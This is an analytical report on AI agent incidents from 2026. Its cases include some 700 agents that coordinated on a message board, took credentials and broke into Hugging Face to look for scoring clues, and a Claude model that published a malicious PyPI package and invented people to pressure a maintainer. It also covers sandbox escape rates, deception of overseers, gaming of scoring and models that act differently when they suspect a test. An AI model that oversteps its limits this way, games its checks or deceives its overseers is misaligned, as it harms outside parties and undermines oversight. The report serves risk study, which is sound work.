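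On 9 July, an agent with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget began handing out work and eventually sent hundreds of assignments. The next day, an agent obtained working credentials for Hugging Face accounts and shared them. The agents were looking for clues about the scoring, and Hugging Face seemed likely to have some. Early on 11 July, the same agent extracted data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

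OpenAI says the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face, and that they downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also gained administrator-level access to part of the company's computing infrastructure.

A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process probably shut them down, but it does not know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and made the break-in public on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

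### The impossible tasks

It is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw in a program is enough for an attack, so ExploitGym unintentionally includes some impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. This is probably lower than ExploitGym's estimate because models can sometimes get a correct answer in an unintended way.

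These 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. So the risk varied greatly between runs, and OpenAI might have avoided most of the trouble by removing the unsolved tasks, without running many fewer agents.

This weakens the idea that the number of agents alone caused the incident. But broken tasks are partly a problem of scale, since a laboratory with 50 tasks could check each one by hand. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that the size of its training runs makes it hard to ensure that an agent can solve every problem as intended.

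### How the runs affected each other

Agents that share a cause of failure tend to fail together. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same research model. They took their tasks from the same flawed set and relied on the same internal service.

Suppose that one test environment in 100 has a fault, that every agent in a faulty environment causes an incident, and that each environment holds 100 agents. Each run then has a 1 percent chance of causing an incident. If a laboratory did 100 independent runs, it would have a 63 percent chance of at least one incident. If it put all 100 agents in a single environment, that chance would be only 1 percent, but a fault would cause 100 incidents at once. The expected number of incidents is one in both cases. Shared causes therefore make incidents come in rarer, larger groups, and a small laboratory can easily go for years without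 one.

Communication between agents can raise the risk itself, even if the number of agents stays the same. Suppose an attack requires two discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. An isolated agent has a 1 in a million chance of making both, so the chance that any of 1,000 isolated agents succeeds is about 0.1 percent. If the agents share what they find, the two discoveries can come from different agents. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 agents makes a given discovery is 63 percent, so the chance that the group makes both is about 40 percent, which is 400 times the risk with isolated agents.

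When agents share discoveries, the risk also grows faster than the number of agents. A group of 10 has about a 0.01 percent chance of making both discoveries, and a group of 100 has about a 0.9 percent chance, which is roughly ninety times the risk for ten times as many agents. A laboratory that tests a few agents at a time would miss this increase almost entirely.

METR writes in its summary that the agents at OpenAI reached milestones they "could not have achieved working on their own". It is more cautious in the body of the report, where it writes that even a single long-running agent of similar ability "likely" could not have reached them, but that this is hard to know without further experiments. Some of the agents' experiments did require a group, because one agent had to risk failing its own task to get information for the others.

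Most of these milestones belonged to the effort to deceive the scoring program, an effort that had not succeeded by 13 July. METR does not rule out that a single agent could have broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the main chain of intrusions to one instance of the research model, although that instance was working among hundreds of others. I expect a lone agent could have managed some of the break-in but would have been much less likely to try it, or to get so far in two days.

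The participation rates support this. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 percent of them quickly took part. Of the "tens of thousands" of agents OpenAI launched, at most about 3.5 percent took part, assuming that phrase means at least 20,000. Part of this gap exists because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to find the board, and they may already have been more willing to break rules. But METR also describes agents joining because they saw the work as useful to the group.

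A developer with spare compute can also raise the risk by giving each agent more time, even without launching more agents. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work on their tasks. Some agents had budgets far beyond what OpenAI offers its customers, and some ran for days.

In training, earlier runs can change later ones. OpenAI discovered afterwards that agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of their environment, which taught the model to do it more. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The model had also trained during the weeks when agents were using the earlier message board. Its many training runs therefore probably raised p, and the test then launched tens of thousands of agents with that higher p.

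A developer can also learn from its incidents and lower p. OpenAI tried this in early July when it replaced the internal service, but agents set up a new message board within about a day of the restart.

### How good is the evidence?

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates and agreed to the questions they would cover. They could not run the research model themselves, and they estimate that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. It withheld some exact quantities, so outsiders cannot calculate a precise rate per run.

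The records were so long that METR had AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent of the attackers. They made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had sometimes misled it.

In a short summary of the same title, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The evidence is enough to show that large numbers of agents can interact in dangerous ways, but one incident cannot show how often this happens.

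### How often does Claude Opus 5.5 try to leave its sandbox?

In the best-known test result, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* from Anthropic's system card. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial tests in which the model could not complete the task without escaping. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026) that the figure also includes attempts to change the sandbox's settings, and that the tests ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic rated every case as low severity because the model crossed a weak boundary, changed nothing, stopped and reported what it had done.

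Neither press account gives the number of runs behind the 1.5 percent figure, so its precision is unknown. Three attempts in 200 runs and 1,500 in 100,000 would both give that percentage, but with only 200 runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.3 percent.

Other tests of Claude models produced very different rates, so multiplying 1.5 percent by all of a company's runs does not work. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, such as telling the model what the sandbox is and what its rules are, reduced this by up to 96 percent. iXBT describes another simulation, in which Opus 5.5 received what looked like credentials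 for a public software registry and took potentially harmful actions in about half of the runs.

| Event | Share of runs | Result if multiplied by 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude model gets into a real organisation's systems during hacking evaluations | 0.004% | 4 |
| Opus 5.5 tries to leave its sandbox or change its settings | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Recent Claude models reach outside a weakened sandbox | 20–33% | 20,000–33,000 |
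| Opus 5.5 takes a potentially harmful action with the credentials | about 50% | 50,000 |

The results differ by a factor of more than 10,000, mostly because the tests put the models in very different situations and count different things.

An incident occurs in ordinary use only if the agent faces a tempting situation, makes an attempt, and succeeds with serious results. An adversarial test creates a tempting situation in every run and measures how often the agent makes an attempt. Suppose that rate is 1.5%, that 1 in 1,000 ordinary runs involves a task the agent can complete only by leaving its sandbox, and that a tenth of attempts have serious results. Then 100,000 ordinary runs would produce about 1.5 attempts and 0.15 serious incidents. Applying the test rate to every run would instead give 1,500 attempts.

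My guess of 1 in 1,000 could be far too low for some kinds of work. At least a fifth of the tasks in ExploitGym seem to have been impossible, so a rate measured on impossible tasks may apply fairly well to a developer's hacking tests but poorly to a customer's spreadsheet work. Anthropic has since added impossible tasks to its wider tests of model behaviour (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026).

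The middle factor may also differ in ordinary use. Safeguards could lower it. But it could be higher, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test, and Opus 5.5 suspected one in about a third of the runs with the credentials.

Mills also reports, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her sources say that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate produces many cases. At a rate of 1.5 percent, it would take about 1.3 million runs to produce 20,000 cases. Either the companies run at least that many tests, or many of the cases come from tests with higher rates. The total also includes failed attempts and tests in which the company tried to make the model misbehave, so most of these cases probably do not count as agent incidents in the sense used here.

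### What does testing at this scale cost?

METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI during its six days there, or roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 or so agent records it studied. The credits paid mainly for AI agents to analyse what had happened, and the total excludes the cost of the original test. At that price, checking the 30,000 clean runs needed to rule out an incident rate of 1 in 10,000 would cost $9 million. Most runs are probably much shorter and cheaper to read, but a small organisation would still struggle to pay for running and checking so many.

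Outside testers are short of time and access as well as money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days with a new model, where they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection with a usage cap. One testing company wanted to build a harder hacking test from unpublished software flaws, but information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Developers also give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side", according to former METR researcher Lawrence Chan.

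A small tester can still show that a model has a dangerous capability, because one success is enough. Showing that a model rarely misuses the capability is much harder, and finding out what thousands of copies do together is harder still. Outsiders mostly depend on the largest developers to run or pay for those last two kinds of test. This gives some support to Eric Xu's suggestion that American companies can feel a risk that others cannot, at least for risks that appear only when many agents run at once.

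### What about customers' runs?

A released model may have millions of users, so customers could easily run more agents than the developer does. If they do, we might expect most incidents to happen among customers.

The figures for developers are incomplete but large. They include the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's search, the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's July tests, and the millions of training and test runs that OpenAI reviewed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of "petabytes of agent activity logs", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. No comparable count of customers' agent runs seems to be public. But if a million customers each started ten agents a day, they would pass Anthropic's 141,006 runs in about 20 minutes. So I think the objection is probably right about the number of runs, at least for popular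 models.

The argument is weaker on risk per run, which may be much lower for customers than for the developer. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its released products could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym, a hacking test. If the same held for all incidents, customers would need more than 100 times as many runs as the developer to cause as many incidents. But OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, and it measured this on only one test. Customers also give agents access to live email, code and databases, where an agent can do damage without escaping from anything.

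Anthropic judges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour is less likely to come from customers' use than from its own internal use. Customers could still have many more small incidents, since this judgement covers only catastrophes.

Timing also supports the claim about incidents. Before a model is released, its developer does nearly all of the runs, and a few outside testers do the rest. If a new model can cause a new kind of incident, the first one could happen at the developer during the months before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", since a misaligned model could already do harm in training or internal tests. For example, the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face had no customers.

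## How much do software and hacking skills add to the danger?

More runs give agents more chances to try something they should not. These attempts may fail, and an agent's skill at software and hacking largely determines whether anyone outside notices them.

### What an agent must be able to do

To cause damage outside its test, an agent has to notice an opening, such as an internet connection that should not be there. Then it has to exploit it, carry out a plan over many steps, and recover when a step goes wrong. A weaker agent that is just as inclined to try fails at one of these steps.

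Claude Mythos 5 did all of this in the most worrying of Anthropic's incidents. The model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Its instructions ruled out internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 then published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Its first attempts to get an account there failed, and it would have harmed nobody if it had given up then, but it kept trying until one worked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used what it gained from one of them to enter a security company's database.

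The ability to recover from errors matters a lot in a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent has a 5 percent chance of making an error at each one. If any error ends the attack, the agent finishes about 19 percent of the time. If it recovers from half of its errors, it finishes about 44 percent of the time, and if it recovers from 90 percent of them, about 85 percent.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

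The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has measured these abilities on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and must copy data out of a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that reuses the results, groups the steps into nine milestones to score partial progress.

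The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and, for the last two rows, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Attempts finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
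| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |

Opus 4.6 was the best model until Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that AISI first announced 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI later announced 3 in 10.

With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. But the newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions have the same name, so a developer's model can become noticeably better at hacking without a new release.

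The range is easier to attack than most serious targets because the network is small, nobody defends it, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The testers also told the agent to attack, so the scores don't measure whether an agent would attack on its own initiative.

They do link skill to the compute used to run a model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI found that recent models gain the most from a larger token budget. A company with plenty of compute for running models therefore gets more attempts from its agents and more skill in each attempt.

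Newer tests suggest AI models' hacking skill has kept rising since May. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on easy, medium and hard hacking challenges. Astra also found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real software that Sol had missed. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

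### Skill and willingness

An agent's skill is how often it succeeds when it tries to do something harmful. Its willingness is how often it tries when it has the opportunity. The expected number of incidents is the number of opportunities multiplied by both rates, as in the earlier estimate for ordinary runs.

Suppose two agents each try to break out of a test in 2 percent of the cases where they could. The weaker one succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts and the stronger one in 50 percent. The stronger agent then causes 50 times as many incidents, although both are equally willing. Further gains in skill can at most double its number of incidents, because it already succeeds half the time, but they would let it succeed at worse things. A fall in willingness could still reduce the number to almost nothing.

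The distinction also applies to misuse, which OpenAI treats as a separate way Astra could lead to severe harm. In misuse, a person supplies much of the willingness to cause harm, so the model's skill matters more.

Some incidents have needed little skill. OpenAI (2026) describes a test by Irregular in which the made-up name of a practice target happened to match a real web address. The test was mistakenly connected to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site through what appeared to be a basic weakness.

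In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar. It accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the session going. Anthropic found that the model then gained administrator access to an outsider's system and read one person's personal information. The finished Opus 4.6 completed only half of AISI's 32 steps on average.

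So an agent well below today's best can cause an incident if the target is weak enough. Greater skill mainly lets an agent get into more targets and do more harm there. This supports the premise about skill for the most serious incidents, but much less for incidents in general.

### The 122 runs of July 2026

Comparing incidents at different companies doesn't separate the effects of skill, willingness, containment and honesty about accidents. AISI unintentionally produced a cleaner comparison in July, when it tested seven models on two simulated networks. It had left the internet connection on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

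AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused harm.

Subtracting the published figures gives the following comparison:

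| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with such an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI ran all the tests, looked for the same things in each, and published the results for every model, so the gap between Mythos 5 and Sol does not come from one company disclosing more than another. AISI also counted actions whether or not they worked, so the table mostly measures how willing the models were to attempt them.

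A gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time if the two models were equally willing, but that figure holds only if the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left messages, accounts and instructions in public, and later agents used them. According to OpenAI, Sol also reused a credential that another developer's agent had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so the nine affected runs are much weaker evidence than nine separate decisions would be.

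The row for the other five models is hard to interpret. AISI's report does not name them, so we can't tell whether they are weaker models. They averaged fewer than nine runs each, and even for the whole group the true rate could be as high as 7 percent. If some were weak, they may have avoided going outside or never come up with the idea.

The test also does not show how these models behave for customers, who normally get them only with filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it appear to the agent that the task could not be solved within its scope. Some models may have received that prompt in a larger share of their runs than others.

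### The supply-chain simulation

AISI then built a test based on such cases. It gives an agent a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts have failed and internet access appears to have been left open by accident. Other language models simulate the result of every command, so no real systems are involved. AISI counts how often the agent, without being asked, turns to a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install.

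AISI reported in September 2026 that Astra carried out such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Unlike the comparison between Mythos 5 and Sol, this one is not confounded by differences between companies, because OpenAI made all of the models.

The finding probably reflects willingness more than skill. The language models that invent the results may let a clumsy attack go ahead, which would make skill matter less than it does in reality. But a more skilled model may be more likely to come up with such an attack.

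OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when its instructions did not mention the internet. The number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this influenced its actions.

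### Do stronger models try more often?

OpenAI's own tests point the other way from AISI's simulation. Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol in nearly all of them:

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a safety check that has just refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a service outside its task during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
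| Follows improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Receives a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI's result for very hard hacking exercises is the hardest to reconcile with AISI's, because both tests gave the agent a task it can rarely or never solve. The results may differ because of what lay outside the task. OpenAI planted a vulnerable service near the exercise as a trap, while AISI's simulation offered what looked like the open internet. OpenAI did not train Astra on such traps, but its training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned to leave nearby test equipment alone without learning to treat outsiders' systems the same way.

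OpenAI also has an interest in these results. It warns that observing no attacks in one test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

Anthropic has data on more models. It rebuilt the situation behind the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to in about 30 percent. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 the most capable model in the set, yet it was less willing than Mythos 5 to take such an action.

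Anthropic also took the records of three real incidents, put nine models in turn at the point just before a harmful action, and recorded how often each one held back:

| Model | Mythos 5 incident | Internal research model incident | Opus 4.7 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 80% | 22–27% | 47–49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | 47–49% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 85% | about 75% | about 82% |

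Opus 5 always held back in one situation and almost never in another, where the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85 percent of the time. Each model took only one turn, following another model's actions, so the percentages don't predict how it would behave over a whole run. But there is no sign in these results that models become steadily more willing to act as they become more capable.

Neither do OpenAI's results for three versions of GPT-5.6 in simulated office work. Luna is the weakest of the three and Sol the strongest, judging by their scores on OpenAI's health tests. Luna caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 19.7 percent of cases, Terra in 13.5 percent and Sol in 18.8 percent. Astra, which is stronger than all three, did so in 3.4 percent.

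Skill has therefore risen much more consistently than willingness, which varies with the situation and with how the developer trained the model. Two models of similar strength can differ greatly in willingness.

### Do better models have fewer accidents?

If an agent attacks an outsider because it has misunderstood its task, a more capable model should make that mistake less often. The leading developers would then have the most skilled agents but perhaps the fewest accidents per run.

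Several incidents did begin with a misunderstanding. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but it found a real one with a nearly identical name and treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the incident, the model acted against the real company in about 69 percent of cases. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 percent, and in most of those cases the model only read data. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Together with the thirtyfold drop in AISI's simulation, this suggests that strong models mostly obey unambiguous rules.

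But a model that is better at interpreting evidence does not always act more safely. During its incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the task, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but did not do so while pursuing a goal. Making the evidence clearer did not meaningfully change its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes this as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness.

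AISI's data also suggest that misunderstanding isn't the whole explanation. In the July test, some agents went outside even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. In the simulation, AISI checked a set of Astra's runs that were especially likely to go out of bounds. Astra had considered the limits of its task in every run but still often exceeded them. Astra often asked for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automatic replies.

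The improvement in newer models may also come more from their training than from their capability. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally decreased across its models, except in Mythos 5. It could not identify a single cause, but more training aimed at good behaviour reduced the problem. A developer that made its model stronger without this training might not see the same improvement.

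Some of the improvement may come from models suspecting that they are being tested. Astra's reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6 percent of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Astra still had an advantage when tasks in which either model voiced suspicion were left out, but a model can be suspicious without writing it down. Apollo Research found signs of suspicion in 41 to 51 percent of Astra's samples, depending on how long the model reasoned, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

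Suspecting that a test is simulated can also make a model look worse. In Anthropic's rebuilt scenario, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30 percent figure could be too high for a real network. However, Mythos 5 made the same statement on the real internet, so it is not much protection if a model does harm only when it believes its environment is simulated.

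Even a real fall in willingness may not reduce incidents, because skill may rise at the same time. If willingness falls from 80 to 30 percent, the success rate would have to rise about 2.7-fold to cancel the benefit. That is impossible if the older model succeeded in more than 37.5 percent of its attempts, but quite possible if it usually failed. Most attempts in AISI's July test failed, but AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert. A more skilled agent might have got its code past the maintainer.

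## Do the known incidents cluster at the most capable developers?

The known incidents mostly cluster at the most capable developers. The table lists 15 confirmed cases in which an agent took an unauthorised action on a system that did not belong to its operator, plus one unconfirmed case involving Meta. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google were involved in 13 of the 15. Ten happened in runs carried out by OpenAI, Anthropic or their contractors.

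| Date | Developer of the model | Who ran it | Purpose of the run | Outside party affected | Who found or disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Anthropic (early Claude Opus 4.6) | Anthropic | Hacking test | An outsider's system, with one person's personal information | Anthropic, in August |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | Irregular, for Anthropic | Hacking test | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Anthropic, in July |
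| April to July 2026 | Anthropic (Claude Mythos 5) | Irregular, for Anthropic | Hacking test | 15 systems, one of them a security company's | Anthropic, in July |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic (internal research model) | Irregular, for Anthropic | Hacking test | A company's web application | Anthropic, in July |
| Not stated | OpenAI | Irregular, for OpenAI | Hacking test | A website whose address matched an invented target | OpenAI |
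| Earlier in 2026 | Google (Gemini) | Not stated | Not stated | Three companies | A press report, which Google confirmed |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Research on medicine spending | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI told the agency in September |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hacking test | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | Hacking test | A public software project and other sites | AISI |
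| Disclosed September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Not stated | A German wiki for programmers | Outside researchers |
| Disclosed September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Not stated | Websites of two US government agencies | OpenAI |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Training | A public chatbot | OpenAI |
| 20 October 2026 | Google, according to the tester | Trajectory Labs | Test with an impossible task | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |
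| 25 October 2026 | Not stated | A security researcher | Test of a hacking tool | WorkOS | WorkOS |
| Disclosed October 2026 | Other companies, not named | Tencent | Evaluation of models | A rival's map service | Outside researchers |
| Summer 2026 (unconfirmed) | Meta | Irregular, for Meta | Hacking test | Not stated | Press reports only |

OpenAI has the most known incidents. In June, one of its agents was researching public spending on medicines when it got past restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health scheme, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The agent reached both public and non-public files, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell the agency that runs the portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.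 OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents accessed websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. AI agents were using it to exchange information. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published.

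In the 20 September case, an OpenAI research model in training contacted an outside chatbot. The company's own monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed, so the run continued for about two and a half more hours until engineers stopped it.

Anthropic's cases are fewer and mostly share a cause. Anthropic found that three occurred in tests with Irregular. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the tests' open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. According to the AI Incident Database, a research model in one of the three cases failed to reach its fictional target and then scanned about 9,000 internet targets. It broke into a real company's application and stopped after identifying the company as real.

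The January case came to light later because Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts. The company found them in August while collecting material for METR. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing further.

GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that all three organisations failed to detect the intrusions, while The State of AI reports that two did.

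There is less evidence on Google and Meta. Tom's Hardware reports in a single sentence that Google confirmed its Gemini models had hacked three companies. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) names Meta among the companies whose models Irregular was testing when some of its simulated networks were connected to the real internet. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) lists Meta's models among those that attacked outside platforms, but an AI system wrote that summary. These two sources aren't enough to count Meta's case as confirmed.

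### One contractor, several clients

Irregular, a firm that leading developers hire, ran the tests in four of the 15 confirmed cases and in the one unconfirmed case. Three of the four confirmed cases resulted from the same misunderstanding, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Some of the apparent clustering at leading developers therefore comes from their use of the same firm.

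This weakens the link between incidents and capability but doesn't remove it. A company probably orders a demanding hacking test because its model is good enough at hacking to need one. A developer with a weak model has less reason to hire Irregular, so Irregular's mistakes are less likely to affect it.

### The cases that happened elsewhere

In four of the confirmed cases, someone other than a leading developer or its contractor was running the agents: AISI, Tencent, Trajectory Labs and a lone security researcher. All four count against the pattern, because the incident claim as defined at the start is about where the agent was running.

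Trajectory Labs, a research company, wanted to see what agents do when a task has no solution. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, it asked agents to get the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and repeatedly told them never to stop. About 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website on 20 October. Epoch AI noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, it recorded 36,411 requests to a test address it had prepared, 487 messages, and more than 200 attempts to access evaluation records. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

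The WorkOS break-in did more damage because the researcher's tool, ARTEX, copied customer data in bulk. Origo reports that the first confirmed access was on 25 October, and that an employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system five days later, after the mass download had finished. At Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. One person's tool may therefore have exposed more customer information than some 700 agents did, although those agents got much deeper into their victim's infrastructure.

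Nobody has said publicly which model ARTEX used. If it was a leading developer's model, the case shows that incidents can happen anywhere such a model is available. If it was a small open-weight model, the case would also be evidence that serious incidents don't require the strongest models.

The timing still supports the claim that incidents appear first at the leading developers. Confirmed incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic date from January to June. AISI's case dates from July, and the other three happened or came to light in October. On the public record, the leading developers were first by about half a year. That lead could shrink if someone searched a smaller laboratory's records from the same months, since Anthropic found its own January case only in August.

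### How many incidents has OpenAI had?

OpenAI has six rows in the table, one for each case, but it could easily have 80 or 100. TechSpot reports that by 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity". OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't establish whether the information was meant to be public, so a notice doesn't necessarily mean a break-in. At that point the company was still searching about 50 petabytes of records, using roughly 7,000 graphics processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

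California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 of those cases public. No court has tested these allegations. If the figures are right, the public did not know about roughly two thirds of the cases.

Outsiders have reported other incidents. Researchers linked the agents to 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where the agents made close to 30 edits (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI agents also allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times in three months (Hale, 2026).

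Anthropic's total of four covers only unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during hacking tests, while OpenAI's notices also cover incidents such as agents leaving messages on a public page, so these counts don't show that OpenAI is 20 or 25 times as dangerous as Anthropic. The most severe case is easier to agree on. By October, OpenAI had found nothing worse than the Hugging Face attack, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

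### METR's look inside four companies

About four months before that attack, METR had studied what agents inside four leading companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, might be able to do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and supervised AI. METR assessed the companies rather than particular models, so it could include models that were not for sale.

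METR looked at the risk of a "rogue deployment", by which it means a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question as a detective might:

- Means: what harmful actions could the agents take?
- Motive: might they attempt them?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed, given the company's safeguards?

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, mainly where progress is easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded what they were allowed to do, either to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. But it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

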